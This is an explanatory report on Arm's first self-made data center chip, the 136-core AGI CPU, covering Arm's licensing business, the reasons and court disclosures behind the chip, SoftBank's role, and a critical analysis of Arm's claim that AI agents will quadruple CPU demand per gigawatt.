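# The Arm AGI CPU: Arm's first data center chip of its own

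## What Arm sold before 2026 and how it was paid

On 24 March 2026, the British chip designer Arm announced the Arm AGI CPU, a 136-core processor for data centers, in San Francisco. Arm had spent 35 years licensing processor designs to other companies, and this was the first finished chip it would sell itself. Chief executive Rene Haas called it "a very pivotal moment for the company" (Cherney, 2026, *Arm unveils new AI chip*, Reuters).

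### Processors and the companies that make them

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs and directs its other parts. A modern CPU contains many cores, which carry out calculations (SiliconANGLE, *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers*, 2026). Each core can work on a separate task, and a small network on the chip connects them. An accelerator, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit), is a more specialised chip that does the heavy arithmetic of AI models. In an AI data center, accelerators generate the model's output, while CPUs pass requests to them, move data and run the surrounding software.

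Every CPU has an instruction set, the fixed list of commands that it can execute. Programmers normally use a tool to translate their code into those commands, so a program translated for one instruction set will not run directly on a processor with another. Servers long ran mostly on x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD. Arm owns a different instruction set, so a company that wants to build a processor compatible with software written for Arm must pay Arm for permission.

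Getting a processor into a data center usually takes several companies. One company designs the chip, and a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips for other firms, manufactures it. Server makers mount the chip on a board with memory and networking and sell the complete machine to a data center operator. For the AGI CPU, Arm (2026) named TSMC of Taiwan as the foundry and ASRock Rack, Lenovo, Quanta Computer and Supermicro as server makers, with Meta and OpenAI among the customers. Until then, Arm had sold parts of designs to the companies that designed chips. Some of those companies also operate data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data center fleets, all design server chips for their own use.

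### Designs and subsystems

Arm's oldest product is the design of a CPU core or another block of a chip, such as a graphics processor or the on-chip network. The industry calls these designs IP, for intellectual property. The customer, or licensee, combines Arm's design with its own blocks, designs the rest of the chip and pays a foundry to make it. Since Arm licenses the same core to many companies, it can charge each of them a fraction of what developing one alone would cost. This saving matters more as chips get harder to design. Arm's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2023), the prospectus for its stock listing, cites estimates by the research firm IBS that designing a chip costs about $249 million for a 7nm manufacturing process and about $725 million for the more advanced 2nm.

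Arm's contracts differ in how much of its catalogue they let customers use. For many years, most customers paid a fixed fee for a single design. Arm Total Access, introduced in 2021, is a subscription to a broad portfolio, including new designs released during its term. Smaller companies and start-ups can take Arm Flexible Access, which costs little per year but excludes the latest products. They can experiment with the included designs and pay a further fee only for those they use in a finished chip. A very small number of companies hold an architecture licence, which lets them design their own cores that follow the Arm instruction set. In 2023, Arm expected fewer new customers for this option because designing a core often did not earn a reasonable return.

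The compute subsystem, or CSS, is a newer and larger product. Arm combines the cores, the on-chip network and other blocks, tests them together and delivers them as a unit, and the customer completes the chip around it. Haas said in Arm's launch keynote that this shortens the time from starting a design to production by a year, and in some cases by 18 months. In its February 2026 letter to shareholders, Arm (2026) reported 21 CSS licences across 12 companies, with five customers already shipping chips.

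Subsystems also brought Arm much closer to making chips, because a customer who licenses one leaves much of the processor's design to Arm. The AGI CPU's design starts from a subsystem that Arm also offers to other companies.

### Fees first, royalties later

Arm charges for IP and subsystems in the same way. The customer pays a licence fee for access to the design and then a royalty on each chip it ships, either a percentage of the chip's average selling price or a fixed sum. At the launch, Jason Child, Arm's chief financial officer, put the royalty at about 5% for CPU IP and about 10% for a subsystem, or $50 and $100 on a chip that sells for $1,000.

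These rates are well above Arm's past average. In its prospectus, Arm estimated that royalties came to about 1.7% of the value of all chips containing its technology in 2022. Much of the gap is probably because older designs carried lower rates. Child said that Arm had essentially doubled its rates between Armv8 and Armv9, the eighth and ninth versions of its architecture, and doubled them again with the subsystems. In 2023, customers had only just begun to ship Armv9 chips. Most Arm chips are also very cheap. Customers reported shipping more than 30 billion of them in the year to March 2023, and Arm's royalties for that year were about $1,675 million, or less than six cents a chip. At the 5% rate, a $1,000 server processor earns Arm $50, about as much as 900 average chips.

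Arm typically earns its first royalty on a new processor four to six years after starting the design. Arm takes two to three years to design the processor, and a customer that licenses it typically needs another two to three years to develop a chip around it. Arm collects no royalty until that chip ships. In the keynote, Haas also put the lag between licence and royalty at two to three years, and said that subsystems already accounted for almost 20% of royalties.

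Royalties can continue for a long time once they start. Many chips remain in production for a decade or more, according to *Capturing AI Demand* (Haas, 2026), a message to investors in SoftBank, Arm's majority owner. About 46% of Arm's royalties in the year to March 2023 came from products it released between 1990 and 2012. Arm therefore treats a good year for licences as a sign of future royalties, though a licensee may cancel its chip or sell fewer than it hoped.

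The two kinds of income also vary differently from quarter to quarter. Arm generally records the licence fee for a particular design when it delivers the design, so a few large contracts can raise a quarter's revenue considerably. It spreads the fee for an open-ended subscription over the term. Royalties rise and fall with customers' shipments. Arm first estimates them, then corrects the figure the next quarter, when customers report their sales. In the quarter to June 2023, with the economy slowing and customers working through unsold stock, royalty revenue fell to about $400 million from about $434 million a year earlier, while licence and other revenue rose from $258 million to $275 million.

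### From phones to data centers

Arm began in 1990 as a joint venture of the British firm Acorn Computers, Apple and the chip maker VLSI Technology. Haas told the launch audience that the company's processor had to draw very little power, because it was meant for a battery-powered handheld organiser, and had to run cool enough for a plastic package. He also said that when someone unplugged the first development board with an ARM1 processor, the processor kept running on current leaking from the other chips on the board.

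Arm's designs used little power, which suited them to mobile phones, where they caught on in the mid-1990s, and later to smartphones. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) states that more than 99% of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026 contained its technology, and that more than 350 billion Arm-based chips have shipped in total. The company relied heavily on the smartphone market for a long time. TechCentral reported that smartphones and consumer electronics still supplied more than half of its royalty revenue in 2023.

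The server market was much harder to enter, mainly because of software. Arm started investing in it in 2007, when there was no established base of server hardware and programs for its instruction set, and by its own account it took over ten years to begin gaining share. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in September 2016 and took it off the London and Nasdaq exchanges, where its shares had traded since 1998. Haas, who sits on SoftBank's board, credits the purchase with letting Arm invest in areas that it could not afford to pursue as a public company, including the cloud and cars. But Arm's server effort was already nine years old by then, so the purchase can at most have sped it up.

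Arm dates its entry into cloud computing to 2018. In 2019 it launched Neoverse, a family of CPU designs for data centers. Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business, said in the keynote that Neoverse made it much easier for customers to build their own server chips, and that they then began adapting software to a common platform. Each large company that adapted software left less of that work for the next. Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt and Nvidia's Vera are all Arm-based CPUs. In a statement Arm published with the AGI CPU's launch, James Hamilton of Amazon said that Graviton powered most of the computing capacity Amazon's cloud division added in 2025.

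Arm clearly gained a lot of ground in data centers between 2022 and 2026, but its published figures are not directly comparable. Its prospectus puts its share of the cloud computing chip market at 7.2% at the end of 2020 and 10.1% at the end of 2022. Those percentages cover cloud providers in general and include networking chips. Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026), which contains its May 2026 shareholder letter, gives a figure of about 50%, but this is a share of CPU computing among the top hyperscalers only, the companies most likely to have an Arm chip of their own. The figures therefore don't show that Arm's share grew fivefold.

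The prospectus was for Arm's return to the stock market in September 2023. SoftBank offered 95.5 million shares at an expected $47 to $51 each, planned to keep about 90% of the company and was to receive all the proceeds. The companies that expressed interest in buying up to $735 million of the shares between them included Apple, Google, Nvidia, Samsung, TSMC, Intel and AMD. Intel and AMD used Arm's designs in some of their chips, although their x86 processors compete with Arm-based ones in servers. Arm sold no finished chips in competition with any of these companies, which made it easy for them to hold its shares.

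### The size of the licensing business

Arm's fiscal year ends on 31 March, so FYE26 ran from April 2025 to March 2026. SoftBank's reports call the same twelve months "fiscal 2025". The AGI CPU came in the last days of that year, so FYE26 gives a fair picture of Arm as a licensing company. The table compares FYE26 with FYE23, the last full year before Arm's listing, using figures from the prospectus and the May 2026 shareholder letter.

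| | FYE23 | FYE26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $2,679 million | $4,920 million |
| Royalties | $1,675 million | $2,613 million |
| Licences and other | $1,004 million | $2,307 million |
| Gross margin | 96% | 97.5% |
| Research and development | $1,133 million | $2,776 million |
| Operating income | $671 million | $900 million |
| Total Access licences | 18 | 56 |
| Flexible Access licences | 203 | 329 |

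Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells. Arm's is very high because signing a licence or collecting a royalty costs it almost nothing. Its cost of sales was $121 million on revenue of $4.92 billion, and its adjusted gross margin was 98.2%. A company that sells chips must pay to have each one made, so its margin cannot come near Arm's, even if, as Child argued, it makes more dollars of profit per chip.

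Arm had sold hundreds of licences, but five customers supplied about 57% of its revenue in FYE26. They included SoftBank itself and Arm China, a separate company that sublicenses Arm's designs to Chinese customers.

Arm's main expense is engineers. Between FYE23 and FYE26, revenue grew by 84% and operating income by only 34%, while research and development spending rose to almost two and a half times its FYE23 level. Haas attributed the FYE26 increase in that spending to new CPU architectures, more compute subsystems and the company's first line of chips.

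## 2023 to early 2026: why Arm decided to make a chip

Haas already wanted Arm to sell chips when Meta asked the company for one, probably in late 2023 or early 2024. He had proposed the idea to Arm's board about two years earlier. In Arm's investor session on the day of the launch, however, he said that customers had "pulled" the company into selling chips.

### The plans that came out in court

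The evidence for the earlier proposal comes from a lawsuit Arm filed in August 2022 against Qualcomm, one of its largest licensees, over processor designs Qualcomm had acquired with the start-up Nuvia. At the trial in December 2024, Qualcomm's lawyers used Arm's internal messages and documents to argue that Arm increasingly saw Qualcomm as a competitor. Qualcomm won on two of the three issues before the jury, and in September 2025 the judge decided the third in its favour. Arm has appealed.

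Some of the documents date from 2019 and concern a plan code-named Picasso, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tech supplier Arm plans to hike prices* (2025). Arm wanted to raise its annual smartphone revenue by about $1 billion over roughly ten years, partly through higher royalties on ready-made Armv9 designs. In August 2019, its executives discussed a 300% increase.

The largest customers could avoid much of such an increase. Qualcomm and Apple could design their own cores, so they did not need Arm's ready-made ones. In 2021, Qualcomm bought Nuvia, which would help it use even less of Arm's work. That day, Haas complained in a chat message of "rough legacy agreements" with Qualcomm and Apple. Selling chips would let Arm grow without renegotiating those contracts.

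Haas was confident that making a chip would work. Laptop Mag's *Testimony by Arm CEO Rene Haas clashes with a new report* (2025) quotes a December 2021 message from the trial transcript: "Think of it: if we build [a chip], the rest are hosed." In February 2022, while applying to become chief executive, he told the board that Arm should sell chips or chiplets as well as designs. A chiplet is a piece of silicon that a manufacturer joins with others in a package to form a processor.

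Haas told the jury that his comments were the kind of long-term speculation many executives share with colleagues. That fairly describes a chat message, but it is a less accurate description of the presentation he made to the board as a candidate for the job he then got. However, Picasso was about smartphones, and the accounts of Haas's proposal mention no particular chip. The server CPU originated in Arm's talks with Meta.

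### Meta looks for a processor

By 2023, according to Awad, all the other hyperscalers already had Arm programmes, and Arm was trying to win over the next one.

Paul Saab, who has worked on Meta's infrastructure for more than 18 years, said in Arm's launch keynote that the company had tried Arm processors before. In 2014 and 2015, his colleagues adapted HHVM, the software that runs much of Meta's website code, to run on them. It performed well, but suitable hardware became hard to get and Meta deleted the code. After the pandemic, Saab started again without asking his boss. Work was very slow on the team's eight Arm machines, so the engineers used Meta's huge stock of x86 servers to translate the programs for Arm. Five people finished the job in about 90 days in 2022, but Saab said Meta then "had no silicon to buy."

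He can't have meant this literally, because his team had found eight Arm servers, and companies such as Ampere were selling Arm-based server CPUs at the time. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said more precisely that Meta had surveyed the market and found chips that met its performance target or its power target, but none that met both. He placed this "two, two-and-a-half years" before the launch, between September 2023 and March 2024.

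Meta has not said what its targets were or which chips it rejected, so it is hard to judge how far the alternatives fell short. Some of them must have been usable, though. Saab also said that Meta had Arm systems that were good enough for production and made economic sense about two and a half years after the 2022 port. That would be between mid-2024 and mid-2025, well before Arm had a chip to sell, so these systems presumably used another company's processors.

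Arm first offered Meta its designs and subsystems. Awad recalled that Meta liked the subsystem but said it was not in a position to build a CPU around it. Eddie Ramirez, a marketing executive in Awad's division, said in Arm's podcast *Why AI infrastructure needs a new kind of processor* that Meta told Arm "I'd rather you just build the chip" because chip design was not a core part of its business. Meta was also short of time. It used to plan data centers in cycles of four to five years and was trying to cut this to two years or less. Developing its own chip would have taken the usual two to three years, and Meta would have had to assemble much of the team first.

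All of these people had a reason to present the chip as an answer to a customer's need, but there is independent evidence that Meta was looking for one. Qualcomm was also in talks to supply Meta with an Arm-based server CPU, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Arm recruits from customers as it plans to sell its own chips* (2025), and Arm had won at least some of that business by February 2025. This only partly supports Haas's account, because Meta had at least one other company willing to make the chip, and Arm competed with its own licensee for the order.

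Awad said that several customers had asked Arm for more than a subsystem, but the detailed accounts all concern Meta, so it is unclear how much the others influenced the decision. Haas said the requests came before demand from AI agents took off, which Ramirez dates to September and October 2025. Agents later became Arm's main argument for the chip, but they can't have been the original reason for making it.

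### From a tested subsystem to a finished chip

A customer can receive a subsystem at different stages of completion. Arm's annual report lists RTL, which is code that describes what the processor's logic does on each clock tick, and GDSII, a file format that holds the physical layout of the circuits. The later stages are the chiplet and the complete chip. For the AGI CPU, Arm started with its Neoverse V3 subsystem and did the rest of the work itself.

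Arm first had to complete the design. A server CPU needs fast connections to memory, accelerators and network cards, and many of these rely on SerDes, circuits that turn data into a rapid stream of bits and back. Arm had no SerDes technology and tried to buy Alphawave, which did, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Arm recently sought to acquire Alphawave for AI chip tech, sources say* (April 2025). For the AGI CPU, Arm probably licensed these circuits from a supplier. In Arm's launch-day media session (Arm, 2026), Awad said the company had chosen the fastest type of connection for which standard designs existed when the project began.

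In physical design, the next step, engineers decide where each block and wire goes, following the foundry's manufacturing rules. They also check that signals arrive on time and that no part of the chip gets too hot. Mistakes are very expensive from this point on, because correcting the layout after the foundry has started making the chip can require new production tools and months of delay.

Meta and Arm reduced this risk by keeping the first chip fairly simple. Janardhan said they chose a design meant "to minimize risk for this iteration" and to work from the start. The processor consists of two copies of the same piece of silicon, so Arm had only one layout to design and correct. Awad described the package as standard, with "nothing especially exotic about it".

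The first chips then come back from the foundry. To find out whether they work, engineers switch them on, load the basic control software, start an operating system and run tests at different temperatures and voltages. In a film at the end of the keynote, a member of Arm's team remembered getting an email that read "it's alive". Arm and Meta had prepared some of the software beforehand on cloud servers whose chips use the same Arm designs.

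Arm built laboratories in Austin, Texas, for its chip work, which took about 18 months and cost $71 million. The laboratories were a small part of the total cost. Arm spent about that much on research and development every nine days in FYE26.

Arm also needed a supply chain to produce the chip. Eric Hayes, Arm's head of operations, listed wafers (the discs of silicon on which a foundry makes chips), packaging, substrates, assembly and testing. Arm told C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, about its plans very early, partly to secure supply. Hayes said that the suppliers had also spoken to Arm's customers before committing, and that the quantities were small by the suppliers' standards.

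Selling its own chip is a new financial risk for Arm, which is used to licensing. If a licensee orders too many chips, the licensee is left with the unsold stock. With the AGI CPU, Arm must commit money in advance, and it warns in its annual report of excess inventory, manufacturing defects and delays.

After they buy, customers also expect firmware, diagnostic tools and someone to call when a server fails. Awad gave this as a reason for selling only to the largest buyers of computing at first, since supporting many small ones would take too many people. Arm doesn't sell complete servers, so its engineers have to work with the manufacturers that do.

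Haas argued that Arm already knew a good deal about all this because it works closely with customers who build chips and systems, and because most of his senior team had worked in the chip business before. A speaker in the closing film was more modest, saying there were many tasks "that we kind of knew about, but now we understand much better".

Arm needed more people for this work. By November 2024, a recruiter was telling an executive at one of Arm's licensees that the company was moving from designing processors to "also selling its own silicon". Arm's average number of employees rose 18%, from 7,676 in FYE25 to 9,024 in FYE26.

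Spending on research and development also rose, but unevenly. It increased by 75% in FYE24, to $1,979 million, according to Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)* (2026), then to only $2,097 million in FYE25, and by another 32% in FYE26. The first increase probably had little to do with the chip, because Arm returned to the stock market that year and share awards to employees count as a cost. These awards still made up $247 million of the $838 million that Arm spent on research and development in the quarter to June 2026. The FYE26 increase fits the chip's timing better, though the chip was only one of its causes. Arm reports its whole business as one segment, so its accounts don't show what the AGI CPU cost to develop.

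### Reports and denials before the launch

In court on 16 December 2024, Qualcomm's lawyers asked Haas about Arm's ambitions, and he answered, "We don't build chips." Reuters' *Arm CEO downplays ambitions to make its own chip in Qualcomm case* (2024) reports that he was dismissive of the board document and said he was always considering possible strategies. Arm had no chip on the market, so his answer was true in a narrow sense. But by Janardhan's dates, Arm had been talking to Meta for at least nine months, and the recruiter had sent the message about selling silicon several weeks earlier.

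It is not clear how far the project had advanced by then. When asked at the launch how long the chip had been in development, Haas described how the idea arose but gave no date. Janardhan said it was probably two or three years in the making, which would mean work had begun by March 2024. Qualcomm later cited the reported chip and Haas's testimony in a second lawsuit against Arm, according to Laptop Mag's *Qualcomm accuses Arm of 'misrepresenting intentions' in update to second legal battle*.

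On 13 February 2025, two months after the testimony, the Financial Times reported that Arm would launch its own server CPU, with Meta as one of the first customers and a company such as TSMC as the manufacturer. Arm's shares rose about 5% on the news (Bajwa, 2025, *Arm secures Meta as first customer for ambitious new chip project*). The newspaper was right about the product and the customer, but it expected Haas to present the chip as early as that summer, and he did so in March 2026.

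Arm began to speak more openly about its plans in 2025. In July, Haas told investors that the company was considering going beyond designs to chiplets and possibly complete products. In October, Arm and Meta announced a partnership under which Meta would use Neoverse-based servers to run the systems that rank and recommend content in its apps. They presented the AGI CPU five months later.

### SoftBank as owner and customer

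SoftBank holds 86.4% of Arm's shares, according to Simply Wall St's *Arm Holdings plc*, so Haas could hardly have changed the business model against its wishes. But SoftBank wanted the change too. The Financial Times described the chip as a step in SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son's plans to move into producing AI chips.

SoftBank also bought Ampere, which already sold data center chips, the business Arm was about to enter. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that SoftBank was close to a deal worth $6.5 billion, and that the purchase was considered essential to Arm's chip project. That is doubtful for the first AGI CPU, because SoftBank didn't complete the purchase until November 2025, according to Arm's report for the quarter to June 2026. Customers were testing the AGI CPU four months later, and such a chip takes months to manufacture and package, so the design must have been nearly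 or entirely finished by November.

Arm's agreement to use Ampere for development work took effect only in March 2026. It cost Arm $5 million in the quarter to June, or 0.6% of its research and development spending. Arm owned a stake in Ampere before the sale, and the two companies may have exchanged ideas informally. But Ampere's engineers are more likely to contribute to later generations of the chip than to the first.

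SoftBank pays Arm for technology and design services, and Arm counts these payments as licence revenue. The table combines figures from Arm's report, MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* and AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*.

| Quarter to | Revenue from the SoftBank agreement | Share of licence and other revenue |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $126 million | 27% |
| March 2026 | $200 million | 24% |
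| June 2026 | $193 million | 34% |
| September 2026 | $209 million | 27% |

Child told investors that SoftBank was not paying for the AGI CPU. He said the work SoftBank was paying for concerned accelerators for Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, and was separate from the new chip. Earlier reports fit his account. In May 2024, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that a prototype of an Arm AI processor was expected by spring 2025, according to Nomad76's *Arm to Develop In-House Server CPUs, Signs Meta as First Customer*. In February 2025, Harlan Sur, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, wrote that Broadcom had won a contract for an AI chip that Arm and SoftBank were creating for SoftBank's data centers. He thought the contract could bring Broadcom as much as $30 billion in revenue.

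The SoftBank money still matters to Arm's finances while the company builds up its chip business. In the quarter to June 2026, revenue from the agreement was more than twice Arm's operating income of $91 million, although Arm had to pay the engineers who did the work. At the end of June, Arm's balance sheet included $577 million for SoftBank work that it had recorded as revenue but could not yet bill.

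## March 2026: the argument that AI agents need more CPUs

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. At the launch, Haas argued that agents would quadruple the number of CPU cores in an AI data center.

### Haas's argument

Haas started with how a chatbot works. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each question, an accelerator generates the answer token by token, and CPUs pass the question and the answer along. In Arm's launch keynote, Haas estimated that a data center for this kind of work has about 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt of power, including those in the accelerator servers and in separate racks nearby. A gigawatt is about ten times what Palo Alto, California, uses, according to Janardhan.

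Agents send requests to the model themselves, much faster than people do and around the clock, and Haas expected tokens per person to rise at least 15-fold. Agents also act on the model's output, for example by running a payroll or filling in a schedule. This involves a lot of scheduling and moving data, which Haas said accelerators cannot do. He concluded that the same gigawatt would need about 120 million CPU cores. Since power is scarce and accelerators already use most of it, the operator would have to choose CPUs that draw little.

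The step from 15 times the tokens to four times the cores is the weakest part of the argument. An operator that wants 15 times as many tokens needs more accelerators as well as more CPUs, so it could build more data centers of the same kind. The ratio of CPUs to accelerators in each gigawatt changes only if an agent's token requires more CPU work than a chatbot's. That is plausible, because agents run programs and a simple chatbot doesn't, but Haas never showed how he got from there to 120 million cores, a figure he said might be a little low.

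### One bug fix, step by step

Fixing a software bug is a typical task for an agent. For *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of such tasks with the coding agent Claude Code. In 33 runs, the agent used Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, and in 111 it used a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on a GPU in the same machine. The table shows one run in simplified form.

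| Step | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| The computer starts a container, an isolated environment with the project's code in it | CPU |
| The agent program sends the bug report to the model | CPU |
| The model reads the report and asks for a file | Accelerator |
| The agent program opens the file and sends back its text | CPU |
| The model writes a change to the code | Accelerator |
| The agent program saves the change and runs the project's tests | CPU |
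| The model reads the results and either finishes or tries again | Accelerator |

The agent usually repeats the later steps many times. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, it ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Tests took up most of the time the agent spent on commands with Haiku, and almost half with GLM.

A run lasted about six minutes on average with Haiku and eleven with GLM. The model took 40–45% of that time, starting the container and the agent program took 31–48%, and running tools took 13–24%. Haas was therefore right that much of an agent's work happens outside the accelerator. Kevin Weil of OpenAI said the same at the keynote, citing tools in containers and Python scripts as examples of CPU work.

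### Three places for the extra CPUs

Arm names three uses for its chip in an AI data center. The first is the head node, the CPU that feeds and manages the accelerators in a server. It turns text into tokens, prepares data and starts each round of calculations. If it falls behind, much more expensive chips sit idle. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) examines this problem on servers with Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs. *Ready Cohorts* (2026), a paper on running agents efficiently, cites measurements in which a shortage of CPU capacity delayed both the start of GPU work and the conversion of text into tokens. Adding CPU cores could be the economical fix.

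The conversion alone took up to 49% of the wait for a model's first token when the system had already stored most of the earlier conversation, according to a measurement cited in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026). But the number of head nodes grows with the number of accelerators. Better head nodes could justify more cores per server, but hardly most of the 90 million that Haas wants to add to each gigawatt.

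Most of those would have to go into the second use, dense racks of CPUs beside the accelerators. These racks run the agents' containers, so they do the file handling and testing in the bug-fixing example. Arm designed its own racks for the AGI CPU with this use in mind.

The third use is the wider set of services that agents call, such as search engines, databases and business software, which already run on CPUs. In an October 2026 article, *AI agents are changing what CPU performance means*, Awad argued that agents add to this ordinary cloud demand rather than replace it. That is reasonable, but an agent can call a service in another city, so it is unclear how many of these CPUs to count per gigawatt of AI data center. Some of the interest in the chip has little to do with agents. In Arm's presentation to investors, Awad said that the software company SAP wanted the chip so that its database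 could run on Arm in SAP's own data centers, as it already did in Amazon's cloud.

### Fitting 120 million cores into a gigawatt

Arm's standard air-cooled rack holds 60 processors, with 8,160 cores in total, and is rated at 36 kilowatts. These figures can be used to check how much of a gigawatt the CPUs would take.

| | 30 million cores | 120 million cores |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | about 3,700 | about 14,700 |
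| Power at 36 kW per rack | 132 MW | 529 MW |
| Power of the processors alone, at 300 W each | 66 MW | 265 MW |

If every rack drew its full rated power, the CPUs would use more than half of the gigawatt. The real figure is probably lower, because racks rarely draw that much. The processors account for only 18 of each rack's 36 kilowatts, and the rest covers memory, networking, fans and a safety margin.

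Arm's liquid-cooled rack doesn't change the result much. It holds 336 processors, and Awad said it uses about half of its 200-kilowatt rating. But at 300 watts each, the processors alone would use 101 kilowatts, so he probably left out the rack's memory, which totals more than a petabyte. 120 million cores would therefore need between 265 and 529 megawatts when the processors are busy.

This power has to come from the accelerators. If the original 30 million cores were as efficient as Arm's, quadrupling them would cut the power left for everything else from 868 to 471 megawatts, based on the full rack rating. The accelerators would then have to produce about 84% more tokens per watt to keep the data center's output the same, or about 27% more if only the processors' own power is counted. Such an improvement is possible where accelerators spend much of their time waiting for CPUs, but Haas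 gave no measurement of how long they wait.

Two days after the launch, Burke (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, raised a similar objection in *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design*. Burke calculated that Arm's forecast implied about seven CPU servers for every GPU server, with most of the power going to CPUs. Futurum expected the number of CPUs to rise back towards one per GPU, from one for every two or four GPUs when companies built such systems mainly to train models. Burke suggested that Arm's ratio might reflect Meta's recommendation systems, which would make it a poor guide to other data centers.

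Arm has not changed its estimate. In Arm's investor session, before Burke's article appeared, Haas said "we may be under-calling that number". Awad's October article again argued for more CPUs, but it gave no number of cores per gigawatt and so did not address the power problem.

At least one company already has far more CPU cores per accelerator than Haas proposed. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* estimates that a gigawatt supports 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators, so Haas's 120 million cores would provide 200 to 240 for each. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at the Chinese company Tencent that serves agents with nearly 1,000 GPUs and about one million CPU cores, or several million according to another passage. That is at least 1,000 cores per GPU.

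The Tencent cluster is the best support for Haas's ratio, but it is only one cluster. Its operators can run some AI models on CPUs, which an operator with plenty of accelerators would rarely do. The number of installed cores also doesn't show that agents keep them busy.

### The saving of up to $10 billion

Haas also told the launch audience that Arm's chip could save up to $10 billion in capital spending per gigawatt. Burke attributed this estimate to a third party, but Haas told investors it was Arm's own calculation, which he outlined "without giving you the entire formula". He said that a one-gigawatt data center costs roughly $50 billion, that the number of cores rises from 30 million to 120 million, and that Arm's cores use about half as much power as x86 cores. He first gave the resulting saving as $20 billion, then corrected it to $10 billion.

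At $50 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion corresponds to 200 megawatts. If Arm's CPUs save half the power, they must use 200 megawatts where x86 CPUs would use 400. But 120 million of Arm's cores need 265 megawatts for the processors alone. Haas may have counted only the 90 million added cores, which would use 199 megawatts. Saving that same amount would be worth $9.9 billion, though other assumptions could lead to the same total.

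Haas did not disclose the power per core for either processor, which x86 processor he used for comparison, or whether he assumed that an Arm core and an x86 core do the same amount of work. He also did not say what the $50 billion covers, which matters most. If it includes the accelerators, as seems likely, the calculation overstates the savings. An operator that saves 200 megawatts on CPUs can do without some buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, but it would not have bought accelerators for that part of the site anyway. It could use the spare power for more accelerators, but it would have to pay for them. The $10 billion is better understood as a rough value for 200 megawatts of AI capacity than as the amount an operator would save.

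The comparison also assumes that someone would build the x86 version. Based on the rack ratings, 120 million x86 cores at twice Arm's power would need about 1,060 megawatts, which would leave no power for accelerators. An operator using x86 would buy fewer CPUs, so the saving from switching to Arm would be smaller.

### How much CPU time agents use

Burke supported the general case for CPUs with a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel, *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025). He quoted its finding that tools on the CPU take up to 90.6% of an agent's total time, though its summary gives a maximum of 88%. The researchers ran five kinds of agent on two systems, one with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU and the other with a faster H200. The table shows the share of time that four of the agents spent on their main CPU tool.

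| Task | RTX Pro 6000 system | H200 system |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a large document collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Modelling heavy molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Summarising web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Writing code | 25–38% | up to 65% |

The fifth, Toolformer, sends calculations to an online service, and the model took 88% of the time on the first system and 77% on the second. The model also took more than half of the time for medium-sized molecules. The widely quoted maximum therefore applies to particular tasks, not to agents in general.

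Some of the design choices also favoured a high CPU share. The researchers used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which answer faster than the largest ones. To summarise web pages, they used a program that runs on the CPU, though many developers would use the AI model instead. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs. These points don't make the measurements wrong, but the percentages would probably be lower in a data center running large models.

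The coding result supports Arm's argument more strongly. On the system with the faster GPU, the model finished sooner and the tools took up a larger share of the total time. The two systems also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain all of the change. Still, if accelerators improve faster than CPUs, agents will spend a growing share of their time on CPU work.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, conducted a broader study, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. They tested ten agent applications and examined 178,799 real sessions from a single day. In five of the ten applications, parts other than the language model took most of the time. An agent that operates a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time in the simulated desktop.

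Time outside the model isn't always CPU time, however. An agent that did machine-learning research spent 90% of its time on experiments, and its containers used GPUs. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern on FASRC, Harvard University's research computing cluster. Agents accounted for 29.1% of the CPU core-hours and 42.7% of the GPU-hours in the comparison. The jobs that agents start can therefore increase demand for accelerators more than demand for CPUs.

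All of these studies measure how long a step takes, but Haas's forecast is about how many cores a data center needs. A program can run for a minute and leave the CPU almost idle while it waits for a disk or a network. In Zheng and colleagues' bug-fixing runs, CPU-side steps took more than half of the time, but the average agent used only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM.

If all agents were like these, the original 30 million cores would be plenty. At 13.2% of a core per agent, those cores could run about 227 million agents at once, or roughly 400 for every accelerator in The Next Platform's estimate. About 170 of those 400 would be waiting for the model at any moment, which is a heavy load for an accelerator running a large model. In many data centers, the accelerators would probably reach their limit before the CPUs did.

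This rough calculation leaves out the head nodes and the services that agents call. It also relies on an average, though CPU use in the runs was very uneven, with peaks above 175% of a core. An operator needs spare capacity for when many agents are busy at once. Zheng and colleagues used a fast desktop processor, so the same work might occupy a server core for longer. Even so, these corrections would have to be large to turn 13% of a core into a need for four times as many cores.

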